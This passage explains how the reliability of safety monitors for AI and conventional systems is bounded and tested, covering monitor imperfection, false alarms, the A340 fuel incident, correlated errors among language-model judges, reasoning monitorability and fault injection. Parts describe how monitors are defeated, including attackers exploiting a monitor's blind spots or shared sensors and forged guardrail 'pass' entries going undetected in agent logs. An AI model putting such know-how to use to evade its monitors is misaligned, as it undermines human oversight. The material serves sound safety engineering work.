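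The bound also assumes that the monitor's condition fails exactly when the system is dangerous. If it doesn't, the calculation must again include the monitor's coverage. A watchdog may well be perfect, since it is little more than a counter. But if only 5 percent of the detector's dangerous failures affect timing, even a perfect watchdog misses the other 95 percent. That leaves 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, 86 times the total at the table's starting point.

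Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking the condition a monitor checks from the safety case instead of the software's own requirements. Critical software usually meets its written requirements, and when it fails, the mistake is often in the requirements themselves. A monitor that checked the same requirements would contain the same mistake.

### The price in false alarms

For a missed failure, both the main system and the monitor have to go wrong. The monitor can raise a false alarm by itself, so the main system's reliability gives no protection. The matching formula is

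rate of false alarms ≤ M2 + FB2|np × PB2

PB2 is the probability that the monitor contains a fault that could cause a false alarm. FB2|np is the rate of false alarms if it contains such a fault ("np" stands for "not perfect"), and M2 is the rate due to shared parts. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that if false alarms have serious consequences and nothing is known about FB2|np, PB2 may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶. Tests that produce no false alarms could support a value of about 10⁻³ for FB2|np, and PB2 could then also be about 10⁻³.

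To decide whether a monitor is worth having, an engineer multiplies the rates of prevented failures and false alarms by their costs and compares the results. In the example above, the monitor prevents almost 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures an hour. If it raises 10⁻⁶ false alarms an hour, it is worthwhile as long as a false alarm costs less than about 100 times as much as a dangerous failure. A perception monitor that prevents failures at the same rate but raises 360 false alarms an hour, the rate worked out earlier for ten images a second, is worthwhile only if a dangerous failure costs at least 3.6 million times as much as a false alarm.

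The formula would not have predicted those 360 alarms, because a monitor can implement its condition perfectly and still reject good data, as happened on Flight 903. Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat how well the condition matches the danger as a matter of reliability, not perfection, so engineers have to measure it.

Attempts to avoid false alarms can also increase missed failures. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled fuel transfer between the tanks, and the aircraft used whichever was in better health. Both had known faults, and the one in charge could not send its commands to the pumps. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

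The aircraft had an independent monitor for low fuel levels, but the cockpit warning computer ignored its alarm unless the aircraft had recognised that both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, because the fuel computers had better data than the monitor. In terms of the formulas, the designers had reduced false alarms by raising M1. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. They expect such a monitor would have warned the crew much earlier and rarely raised a false alarm.

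### Who can justify a probability of imperfection?

The bound is only as trustworthy as the value used for PB. The evidence for a low value is strongest when the monitor is small enough to analyse completely. Its developers would write a formal specification, confirm that it captures the safety property, use a computer to check a proof that the program meets the specification, and test the program. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for such monitors. But they admit that nobody has experience assessing these probabilities, so they have little idea what values assessors would choose in practice.

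A single failure in these final tests would prove the monitor imperfect and end the claim. Littlewood and Rushby say that developers would then have to replace the whole channel rather than repair the one fault, presumably because the fault would show that the development process lets faults through.

It is less clear how much failure-free tests support the claim. Littlewood and Rushby cite work showing that a growing record of failure-free operation should lead people to believe that software is perfect, rather than that it has a very small probability of failure. But Zhao and colleagues report that, in the worst case, even an infinite number of successful tests does not raise confidence in perfection. Which conclusion holds depends on what assessors believe before the tests.

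Suppose an assessor thinks a monitor is equally likely to be perfect or to fail about once in a billion demands. After a million successful tests, the chance that it is perfect is barely above 50 percent, because the imperfect version would almost certainly have passed too. If the assessor instead expects an imperfect monitor to fail about once in 1,000 demands, passing the same tests makes perfection almost certain. Testing alone therefore gives little support for perfection unless the assessor has good reason to rule out tiny failure probabilities.

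### Quasi-perfect channels

The difference between a perfect monitor and one that fails once in a billion demands may not matter in practice. Zhao and colleagues therefore call a channel "quasi-perfect" if its probability of failure per demand is at most some small number ε. In their example, a reactor's protection system faces about two demands a year for 50 years. For a 99 percent chance of no failure in those 100 demands, ε should be about 10⁻⁴.

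Tests can support this weaker claim because they no longer have to distinguish a perfect channel from an almost perfect one. A channel with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ has only a 1 percent chance of passing all of 46,000 independent, realistic tests, and a less reliable channel has an even smaller chance. How much an assessor's confidence rises depends on how reliable they expect a quasi-perfect channel to be. An assessor who starts with 50 percent confidence in quasi-perfection would end with about 99 percent if a quasi-perfect channel would almost certainly pass all the tests. If its failure probability might be only just below 10⁻⁴, their confidence could rise much less, because such a channel would probably fail a test too.

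If PN is the probability that channel B is not quasi-perfect, the new bound is

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ ε × (1 − PN) + pA × PN

The second term is the same as in the original bound, with "not quasi-perfect" in place of "imperfect". The first term covers the case where B is quasi-perfect but still fails. This term doesn't include pA because B's few failures might occur on exactly the demands where A fails, which is again the problem of shared hard cases.

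Even a small ε can therefore raise the bound considerably. With pA at 10⁻³, PN at 10⁻² and ε at 10⁻⁴, the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, about 11 times the result for a channel with the same chance of being strictly perfect. Reducing ε to 10⁻⁶ lowers the bound to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ but raises the number of tests needed to 4.6 million. Zhao and colleagues show that for some values their bound is less pessimistic than their earlier bounds based on strict perfection, and that it responds better to new evidence.

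Quasi-perfection suits a reactor better than a car because a reactor places so few demands on its monitor. If a million cars each placed one demand on their monitors per year for ten years, a 99 percent chance of no failure in the fleet would require an ε of 10⁻⁹. Supporting that value in the same way would take 4.6 billion successful tests. The engineers could not count each camera frame as a test. Zhao and colleagues point out that a demand on a reactor is the sequence of events from the departure from safe operation to the shutdown, not one cycle of the control program. By the same reasoning, one pedestrian crossing the road is one demand, however many frames it takes up.

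### Why a learned monitor cannot use the bound

Under Littlewood and Rushby's result, a monitor that is itself a neural network can't be credited with any risk reduction. All the perception monitors tested on the runway images missed some of the network's errors, so PB1, the probability that the monitor is imperfect, is 1. The bound is then M1 + FA, which is no better than having no monitor.

Passing every test would slightly strengthen the case that a learned monitor is perfect, but developers would still lack the other evidence, because a network with millions of weights is not simple and there is usually no exact specification to prove it against. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) explains that a monitor for conventional software can check a clear definition of unsafe behaviour, whereas a monitor built only from examples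 has to predict whether the current input is safe, so its guarantee can only be statistical. The paper notes that a monitor could make any network safe by rejecting every input, but the network would then be useless. A useful statistical guarantee therefore has to cover both the confidence of the monitor's verdicts and how many future inputs it can judge with that confidence.

The same limitation appears in *CENTRY* (2026), a mathematical model for estimating and regulating the risk of AI systems over time. It distinguishes a system's risk rating from its real risk. One of its theorems shows that if a system always keeps its rating within a safe margin, the chance that its real risk exceeds its limit is at most the dangerous false-negative rate, which is the chance that the rating is acceptable while the real risk is not. The theorem removes every other source of error, but someone still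 has to measure that rate for each system.

Timers and range limits could plausibly be perfect monitors, but the conditions they check cover few of a neural network's dangerous failures. Monitors that cover more are usually learned, and how much risk reduction they can be credited with depends on their measured error rates.

### A bound from measured error rates

Kaczmarek (2026, *Neurocomputing*) gives an upper limit on the probability of failure over a fixed period when the monitor is known to make mistakes. According to *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), Kaczmarek treats the monitor as a sensor with random errors and calculates the limit from the monitor's measured rates of missed failures and false alarms, and from the distribution of its detection times.

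A simplified calculation, which is not Kaczmarek's own, shows how such rates combine. Suppose a car's detector fails dangerously 10⁻⁴ times an hour and the car drives for 1,000 hours. The expected number of dangerous failures is 0.1. The monitor misses 5 percent of them and detects 2 percent of the rest too late, so 6.9 percent get through. The chance of at least one such failure is therefore at most 0.69 percent, compared with about 9.5 percent without the monitor.

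False alarms add another 0.1 percentage points over the same period if the monitor raises one every 100 hours and each unnecessary stop has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a crash. The total risk is then about 0.8 percent, a twelvefold reduction. This is much smaller than the 90-fold reduction in the earlier example with shared parts, but it doesn't depend on the monitor being perfect.

The calculation doesn't require the monitor's errors to be independent of the detector's, provided that engineers measure the monitor's miss rate on the detector's real failures, which already include the hard cases. But the measured rates must still apply on the road. A bound based on ordinary runway images, for example, would be far too optimistic in heavy noise, where the monitor on internal values caught a much smaller share of the network's errors. Engineers can partly allow for this by measuring separate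 rates for rain, darkness and other conditions.

Al-Eryani objects that measured rates do not help against a deliberate attack. An attacker who discovers one kind of failure that the monitor misses can cause it repeatedly, and the monitor would miss it every time, even if its average miss rate were 5 percent. The paper is about mobile networks, where a monitor may rely on measurements from handsets that an attacker controls. The attacker does not even have to falsify these measurements, and can instead create bad conditions for the handsets to report accurately.

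Littlewood and Rushby's bound is more robust against an attacker who can only choose the demands. Such an attacker could make the complex channel fail every time, raising its failure probability, pA, to 1. The system's failure probability would still be at most PB, the probability that the monitor is imperfect, because a perfect monitor misses no cases that the attacker could exploit. An attacker who can also falsify the sensors that both channels share can defeat even a perfect monitor.

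## What makes a monitor independent, and what does independence cost?

A monitor is independent of the system it watches if the faults that make the system dangerous don't stop the monitor from working. Even if engineers build the two separately, both may rely on the same power supply, camera or mistaken idea of what counts as dangerous. Removing these shared dependencies costs money, uses computing time and reduces performance, so designers have to choose which ones to remove.

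### What a monitor can share with the system

The table gives examples for the car's detector. In each case, one fault gets past both the detector and its monitor.

| What they share | A failure that gets past both |
|---|---|
| Power and clock | The clock stops, so the detector freezes and its timer stops counting |
| Processor and memory | A stray write to memory corrupts the box list and the monitor's threshold |
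| Sensors | Mud covers the camera, so the detector reports an empty road and the monitor has no evidence against it |
| Training data | The data contained no pedestrians in reflective strips, and both networks miss them |
| Requirements | The specification omits wheelchair users, so the detector ignores one and the monitor accepts the omission |
| Development team | The team measures distances from the roof instead of the front bumper, and makes this mistake in both programs |
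| Update channel | One faulty update damages the detector's weights and disables the monitor's alarm |

Shared hardware is the easiest dependency to find because it appears on the circuit diagram. *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems*, an article in *In Compliance* magazine, examines a watchdog built into a processor chip. The watchdog and the processor share an oscillator, memory and a power supply, so a failure in any of the three can stop both. The article recommends a dependent failure analysis, in which engineers look for every resource the watchdog shares with the system it protects. They often conclude that the watchdog needs its own clock, a reliable power supply and a separate chip.

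Shared sensor processing is easier to overlook. Airbus uses separately developed programs in its flight-control systems, and when Littlewood and Rushby wrote in 2012, there had apparently been no critical failure in the parts that used them. But in October 2008 an A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because of a poor algorithm for removing spikes from readings of the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). That algorithm had no separately developed backup. Littlewood and Rushby take the accident as a warning that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system.

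A monitor on separate hardware can still make the same mistakes as the system it checks if the two share training data, requirements, developers or updates. Mistakes in the requirements are especially hard to find, since engineers usually derive their tests from the same requirements. A detector that fails to detect wheelchair users would pass every test based on a specification that omits them.

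### The A340 fuel emergency

The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007) explains how the A340 described earlier lost engine power in 2005 without the crew getting a low-fuel warning.

About three hours after take-off, the fuel computer in charge stopped sending commands to the pumps and valves, and also stopped sending warnings. From then on, each engine could use only the fuel already in its own tank. Almost eight hours later, the tank for engine 1 ran dry and the engine stopped. Engine 4 began to lose power a few minutes afterwards, but recovered when the pilots opened valves that let it draw fuel from other tanks.

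Three safeguards should have revealed the problem before then:

- The standby computer should have taken over. But the computers rated their own health, and the standby had probably given itself the lower rating, so a computer that could no longer send commands stayed in charge.
- Each computer contained a second processor that calculated the fuel level with a different algorithm. If an expected low-fuel warning did not go out, this processor should have cut off the computer's outputs, which would have handed control to the other computer. A programming error in the software version then in use had removed this ability.
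- The units that collected readings from the tanks sent their own low-fuel signal as a backup, but the cockpit warning computer disregarded it because it still counted at least one fuel computer as working.

The backup signal would have given the crew useful time. It was set to start when 704 to 840 kg of fuel remained in the tank for engine 1. That tank went from 2,000 to 1,000 kg in half an hour, so the signal probably started 21 to 25 minutes before the engine lost power. The centre tank still held more than 5,000 kg.

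The rule that both fuel computers had to fail first was probably intended to prevent false alarms. But it meant the backup could help only when the aircraft had already detected both failures, and the crew would have received a separate warning then anyway. The backup gave no protection against a failure that the computers did not report, which is when a backup is most useful. A false alarm would also have done little harm, since the pilots would only have worked through their standard fuel checks.

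Littlewood and Rushby trace the incident to a deeper fault in the requirements, a flawed criterion for judging whether a fuel computer was healthy. That criterion determined which computer took charge and whether the warning computer would accept the backup signal, so one mistake made both decisions wrong.

Even the evidence the pilots used to check the system depended on the failed computer. They opened the fuel page six times in the hours before the engine stopped, for about 12 seconds at most. The total fuel on board was correct, and nobody required them to check how it was distributed. When they later moved fuel manually, the arrows that normally show a transfer did not appear, because only the computer in charge could produce them. The crew took about six minutes to realise that the transfer was working.

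The aircraft's history also shows how false alarms lead people to disregard a monitor. Crews on this type of A340 could expect a fuel-computer fault message on half of their flights, usually because the clocks of two processors in a computer had drifted apart. Maintenance staff largely ignored the message, and Airbus told them to investigate no further if a reset worked. On this flight, a fault message appeared shortly after take-off, a reset failed, and the crew flew on without any further fuel warning.

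The Air Accidents Investigation Branch recommended that the backup signal should always trigger the warning, whatever the condition of the other fuel systems. It also asked European and American regulators to require large aircraft to have a low-fuel warning independent of the systems that control and measure the fuel. European rules already required an independent warning on smaller aeroplanes and on helicopters.

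### Programs and models that make the same mistakes

Separate teams writing programs for the same task can still make the same mistakes. As described earlier, a second program helps on average but does not fail independently of the first. This finding comes from experiments by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, among others.

Recent studies raise the same problem for using one language model to check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used hundreds of models' recorded answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

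| Collection of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company or were built on the same architecture. But choosing models from different companies did not always prevent this. On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

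More accurate models also had more similar errors. In the regression for Helm, when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate, the figure rises to about 74 percent. Replacing both the main model and its monitor with more accurate ones may therefore reduce the total number of errors but also reduce the share that the monitor catches.

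The effect on a monitor depends on how the monitor works. Suppose a second model checks the first by answering the same question and comparing the answers. An error gets through only if the second model gives the same wrong answer. If the second model is wrong on half of the first one's errors, and its answer matches in 60 percent of those cases, 30 percent of the errors get through. If the models chose their wrong answers at random, about 17 percent would get through on Helm. Kim and colleagues measured how often the answers match when both models are wrong, so an operator would still have to find out how often both are wrong together.

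Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each model used as a judge in this way overrated less accurate models, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also underrated more accurate models, because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. In a monitor, accepting wrong answers would lead to missed failures, and rejecting right ones would lead to false alarms.

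Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on at least 81 percent of questions even if their errors are unrelated, so the raw agreement rate is misleading. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

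The agreement score is 0 if two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and it approaches 1 as their answers become identical. The calculation uses the probability each model gives to every option, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

The researchers then had nine judge models, working without an answer key, mark free-text answers to 8,707 questions. Judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this correlation arose because better models are both more similar to a good judge and more often right. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, a large model from the Qwen family, accepted 71 percent of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67 percent of those from a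 large Llama model, even though the small Qwen model scored 41 percent on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model scored 51 percent.

Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. The models in both studies are now old, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also reports frequent shared errors in a more recent test. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. If 15 models were each right 80 percent of the time and made unrelated errors, a majority vote would be right more than 99 percent of the time.

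Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since even models with nothing in common may choose the same wrong option if it is much more plausible than the others. The cause of the agreement doesn't affect a monitor's ability to catch the error, but if the cause is the question, choosing a model with different training data may not help much. All three studies used exam-like questions, so they are weaker evidence about monitors that look for something simpler than the right answer, such as an attempt to delete a file.

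### When the main system is retrained

A monitor can become much less useful even if it doesn't change, because its value depends on which errors the main system makes. Suppose the car's detector makes 100 dangerous errors in a million frames. A flicker check catches the 60 that come and go but misses the 40 that stay the same from frame to frame. Retraining then removes 50 of the flickering errors and none of the steady ones. The detector now makes half as many errors, but the share the monitor catches falls from 60 to 20 percent, and 40 errors still get through. If retraining also turned five of the remaining flickering errors into steady ones, 45 would get through, and the car would be less safe than before even though its detector had improved.

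*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends monitoring methods that differ as much as possible from the training methods, because the monitor is meant to catch problems that training failed to remove. For example, if developers penalised the detector during training whenever its boxes flickered, they could no longer expect a flicker check to catch much. According to the paper, using a monitor to guide development could weaken it, but the effect would probably be minor in practice and smaller than the safety benefit.

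Retraining can also make a system easier to monitor. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of trouble. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that training models on tasks with automatically checkable answers improved this monitoring for some kinds of training data, but models did not generally become easier to monitor as they became more capable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trained a small model to be easier to monitor. On three safety benchmarks, two monitors that read its reasoning then predicted better whether its answer would be safe. So did an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numerical values.

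Operators can't predict from either result how a given update will affect a given monitor. They therefore need to measure the monitor's missed failures again on each new version of the model, even if the monitor has its own hardware, sensors and developers.

### What independence costs

Independence from hardware faults is fairly cheap. A timer on the processor chip adds almost no cost, because most processors already have one. In Compliance magazine reports that external watchdogs built into power-supply or voltage-monitoring chips are becoming popular because of their low cost, and that a separate processor is the most flexible and most expensive option. An external timer also adds a data link that can fail. Analog Devices describes a watchdog chip that adds a check byte to each message to detect such failures.

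The table compares these options with a second sensing channel, such as a lidar with its own processing.

| Design | What it costs | Shared causes it removes | What can still defeat both |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip timer | Little beyond the code that signals it | Few or none, unless it has its own clock | Faults in the chip's clock, memory, power supply or processor |
| External timer | A small chip or part of the power-supply chip, and a data link | Clock, memory and processor, and power if the timer has its own supply | Any fault that leaves the signal intact, such as a wrong box list |
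| Separate processor | A second computer, with its own program to write, test and update | The same hardware causes, and some software faults if its program is different | Bad sensor data and mistaken requirements |
| Second sensing channel | A sensor, its wiring and calibration, more computing, and stops when the sensors disagree | Faults and blind spots of the first sensor | Conditions that affect both sensors, and mistaken requirements |

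Designers can combine the cheaper options. In Compliance describes one arrangement in which each processor core has its own timer and an external timer monitors the whole chip. If one core hangs, its timer restarts that core alone. If the restart fails, the external timer can switch the power off and on again. In another, a single external watchdog has two outputs. The first might trigger a limited reset after 100 milliseconds and the second a full reset after 500. Limited resets keep the system available, but both stages have to finish before the failure can cause harm.

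A more expensive option can be better value. For example, if timing faults cause 5 percent of a detector's dangerous failures, and one in ten of these faults also disables an on-chip timer, moving the timer to its own chip catches at most an additional 0.5 percent of all dangerous failures. If wrong outputs cause 90 percent of the failures, a second sensor that catches only a tenth of them catches 9 percent of the total. The second sensor costs far more, but it catches at least 18 times as many additional failures.

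Independent monitors can also add computing time. If a detector takes 50 milliseconds per image and a second network then runs on the same processor for another 50, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers an extra 1.5 metres before it can respond. Giving the second network its own processor avoids the delay and removes a shared cause of failure, but requires more hardware. Using many models multiplies the computation. The vote on Colombian law required 15 models to answer each question and was still less accurate than the best single model.

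Each part that the designers keep separate adds engineering work. A second program needs its own developers and tests, and a second sensor needs its own calibration. If different people write the monitor's requirements, someone also has to resolve conflicts between the two sets. Some measures take little extra work, such as updating the detector and its monitor in different releases so that one faulty update is less likely to disable both.

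False alarms are harder to avoid. A monitor with separate evidence will sometimes raise an alarm when the system is right. How often this happens depends partly on what the monitor checks. Littlewood and Rushby expect that a monitor of the A340's fuel distribution would rarely have raised a false alarm, so it would have had little need for a rule that made it depend on the fuel computers. Learned monitors can raise false alarms very often. In the runway experiment, the three monitors together rejected 39 percent of the images that the network had got right.

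To compare designs, engineers need to measure protection and lost performance separately. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures. Safety gain is the improvement in safety over the same system without the monitor, residual hazard is the danger that remains compared with an ideal system, and availability cost is the useful operation lost. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes measuring safety gain and availability cost by running the same simulated drives with and without the monitor, then counting the accidents it prevented and its unnecessary interventions.

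*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reports simulator tests of a driving AI with a monitor that uses lidar and a simple geometric program instead of a neural network. If the monitor finds an obstacle that the AI has missed, it brakes the car to a full stop. When the missed obstacle was in the car's lane, the AI alone hit it in all ten runs, and the monitor prevented every collision. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the AI alone passed it safely and finished the route in all ten runs. With the monitor, the car finished only one run, because the monitor had no lane information and braked even though the obstacle was not in the way.

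### Letting the monitor use the AI's outputs

Bansal and colleagues recover much of this lost performance by giving the monitor some information from the AI it checks. Safety engineers usually forbid this because a wrong output from the AI could then cause the monitor to make an error too. The researchers set out conditions under which they believe it is acceptable.

The original monitor has a guarantee based on geometry. Its lidar program is certain to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height *y* satisfies

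*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program. A more distant obstacle therefore has to be taller for detection to be certain. This sets a maximum speed at which the car can always stop after detecting an obstacle. Below that speed, a missed obstacle in the AI's list should not cause a collision.

To decide which AI outputs the monitor may use, the researchers draw a diagram of the AI's functions with arrows showing which ones supply information to others. They then sort the functions by their relation to the obstacle detector, the function the monitor protects against:

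- An independent function has no path of arrows to or from the obstacle detector. The monitor may use its output. Bansal and colleagues put the lane detector in this group.
- An upstream function supplies information to the obstacle detector, as an image-correction step does. The monitor may not use its output, because a single fault there could make the detector miss an obstacle and also stop the monitor from finding it.
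- A downstream function uses the obstacle detector's output, as a route planner does. The researchers exclude these functions because feeding their outputs back to the monitor would create a loop that the proof doesn't cover.

With lane information, the monitor brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores obstacles further away. In the test with the obstacle in the next lane, the car finished seven of ten runs with lane information, compared with one without it, and had no collisions. Both monitored versions took about 15 seconds when they finished. The AI alone took 10.5 seconds, but it exceeded the speed at which the monitor could guarantee a stop.

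Before braking, the monitor can also send the obstacle's location back to the AI's planner and request a new route. If the new route passes the safety check, the monitor allows it. Otherwise, it applies the brakes. The AI in the main experiments could not accept such requests, so the researchers tested this part with another planner in a different simulator, where the car finished 29 of 39 runs. Requesting another route is proven safe only if we assume that the check never approves an unsafe action.

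The guarantee for the lane-aware monitor covers the case where the obstacle detector fails and the lane detector is right. If both are wrong, the monitor may place an obstacle in the wrong lane and fail to brake. Let *f*₁ be the chance that a lane error leads to unsafe behaviour by itself, *f*₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does so without a monitor, and *f*₃ the chance that a lane error also misleads the monitor. When both detectors are wrong, the chance of unsafe behaviour is:

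| Design | Chance of unsafe behaviour | Example with *f*₁ = 0.2, *f*₂ = 0.9, *f*₃ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ | 92% |
| Separate monitor | *f*₁ | 20% |
| Monitor that uses lane information | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ | 56% |

Bansal and colleagues call the increase in risk over a separate monitor marginal. That is true if lane errors rarely mislead the monitor, but in this invented example the risk almost triples. They also argue that the guarantee is no weaker, because a car with wrong lane information is dangerous anyway and the original guarantee did not cover lane errors. But when the lane information is wrong, the lane-aware monitor might not stop the car for an obstacle ahead that a separate monitor would still catch.

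How much this matters depends on how often the two detectors fail together. The researchers call detectors independent if neither supplies information to the other, which allows both to depend on a common source. In their experiments, a single neural network produced both the lane estimates and the obstacle list from the same camera and lidar data. Glare on the camera or a fault in the network's early layers could make both wrong at once.

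The experiments could not reveal this weakness because the researchers assumed that the lane estimates were correct and staged each missed obstacle by recording the AI's driving on a clear road and replaying it with an obstacle present. They also assumed working sensors and stationary obstacles, and simulated only daylight and clear weather. To justify using the lane-aware monitor on a real road, a manufacturer would need to measure how often the lane estimates are wrong in the frames where the detector misses an obstacle.

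## How can a monitor itself be tested?

If a monitor has raised no alarm for a year, there may have been nothing to detect, or the monitor may not be working. Its power may have failed, mud may be covering its camera, or its alarm may not reach the brakes. The record looks the same in every case. On the A340 that ran two fuel tanks dry, the backup low-fuel signal probably started on time, but the cockpit warning computer disregarded it. To tell whether a monitor works, engineers have to give it something to detect. They also have to repeat the test, because the monitor can fail later and the system it monitors can change.

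### Fault injection

In fault injection, engineers cause a known failure and check whether the monitor raises an alarm. For the car's detector, they could freeze the camera image, corrupt one of the model's weights or delete a pedestrian from the list of detected boxes. They also run the system without a fault to count false alarms. *FaultGene* (2026) describes common methods for testing driving software on real hardware: delaying the time stamps on sensor data, shifting a sensor's recorded position, and flipping bits in the processor's registers.

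Engineers should report results separately for each failure type, because an average can hide a type that the monitor never catches. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, injected ten types of fault into five applications in which several language-model agents work together. They gave the logs to other language models and asked what had gone wrong. The table shows how often one of these models, DeepSeek-v4-pro, included the right answer in its top three guesses, for six of the ten types.

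| Injected fault | Identified |
|---|---|
| A tool returns an error | 24 of 25 |
| A request to another agent times out | 23 of 25 |
| A tool responds about 15 seconds late | 11 of 25 |
| A task goes to the wrong agent | 10 of 25 |
| An agent repeats the same call | 2 of 25 |
| A guardrail passes a request it should block | 1 of 25 |

The average over all ten types was 34 percent, but none of these six was close to it. A monitor that only had to raise an alarm might do better, because noticing a fault is easier than naming it. But when the guardrail had failed, the models usually reported no fault at all, because a forged "pass" in the log looks exactly like a real one. Giving the models the log of a healthy run for comparison did not help.

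Fixed rules tend to catch only the faults their designers anticipated. *ARGUS* (2026), a system that monitors the health of particle detectors, caught 33.2 percent of 2,720 injected faults with fixed rules and 53.9 percent with a learned monitor. The extra faults the learned monitor caught were of types that no rule covered.

### Bit flips in a particle-physics trigger

Fault injection can also show that a monitor is in the wrong place. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues, 2026) studies a neural network that helps decide, within microseconds, which particle collisions the Belle II physics experiment records. Radiation near the detector can flip bits in the network's chip, so the researchers injected 1,442,840 bit flips into a simulation of it.

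The existing test setup had a watchdog inside the neural-network block and a format checker at the chip's final output. The researchers added liveness checks at four points between the processing stages. Data normally passes each point about every 125 nanoseconds, and a check reported a failure after 2 microseconds without data. They applied the old and new checks to the same simulated runs, so any difference in results came from the checks.

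The watchdog raised an alarm in 77 percent of runs when the faults were in the neural-network block, but never when they were in any other block. The other existing checks detected most of those failures, but often much later. The table shows the average simulated time before the checks registered a failure, with faults injected at the same rate in each block.

| Block with the faults | Existing checks | With liveness checks between stages |
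|---|---|---|
| Preparation of the input | 142.0 μs | 30.3 μs |
| Neural network | 102.6 μs | 46.8 μs |
| Processing of the network's output | 147.5 μs | 59.5 μs |
| Output link | 108.8 μs | 108.8 μs |

For faults in the input stage, the existing checks overstated how long the chip kept working by a factor of almost five. The new checks made no difference for the output link because all four sit before it. The new checks could also point to the wrong block. In a third of the runs with faults in the stage after the network, the network's own output went silent first, because a blocked stage holds up the one before it.

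These times are useful only for comparison. To finish the simulations in a reasonable time, the researchers injected faults several orders of magnitude faster than real radiation would cause them, and nearly every run failed. They also checked only for stalls, overruns and unreadable output, so a well-formed but wrong answer, the equivalent of a missed pedestrian, did not count as a failure.

### How many trials are enough?

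Suppose a monitor detects all of *n* injected faults. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of such a perfect score is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A perfect score in *n* trials therefore supports this claim with 95 percent confidence:

miss rate < 3/*n*

If a monitor catches the fault in all of 300 trials, that is evidence that its miss rate is below 1 percent, because a monitor that missed 1 percent of faults would catch all 300 only about 5 percent of the time. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1 percent, testers need 3,000 trials without a miss. A single miss in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

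The rule applies to each type of failure separately. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, one model identified all 25 tool errors, but that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 11 percent. Showing a miss rate below 1 percent for each of ten types of failure would take 3,000 trials in total.

The same arithmetic limits claims about false alarms. Neither monitor in *ARGUS* raised a false alarm, but the test included only 80 fault-free cases, so the true rate could be as high as 3.7 percent. At that rate, a car that processes ten images a second would have over 1,300 false alarms an hour.

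The trials also have to be independent, so 300 consecutive frames of one pedestrian are closer to one trial than to 300.

### When injected faults differ from real ones

The 3/*n* rule applies only to the types of failure that the engineers injected. Suppose those types make up 80 percent of real failures, and the monitor misses 1 percent of them. The other 20 percent come from a firmware fault that nobody thought of, and the monitor misses half of them. Its miss rate across all real failures is then 10.8 percent, and more trials with the injected types would not reveal this.

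Such gaps are likely because engineers inject faults they can easily produce. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) finds that public driving datasets for adverse conditions mostly cover weather and contain few examples of faults in sensor hardware, calibration or firmware.

Faults inside the network are also difficult to imitate. In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) compared two kinds of deliberately faulty networks with real bugs from four public collections. Some networks had a mistake introduced before training, such as wrong labels in the data. Others were altered after training, for instance by changing their weights. The mistakes introduced before training behaved more like the real bugs, but each one requires retraining the network. Ahmed and colleagues cite a comparison in which a tool that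 alters trained networks produced faulty versions about 61 times faster.

Real bugs would be better still, but reproducible ones are scarce. Earlier work cited in the same paper found that only about 3 percent of deep-learning faults reported on two popular programming sites could be reproduced.

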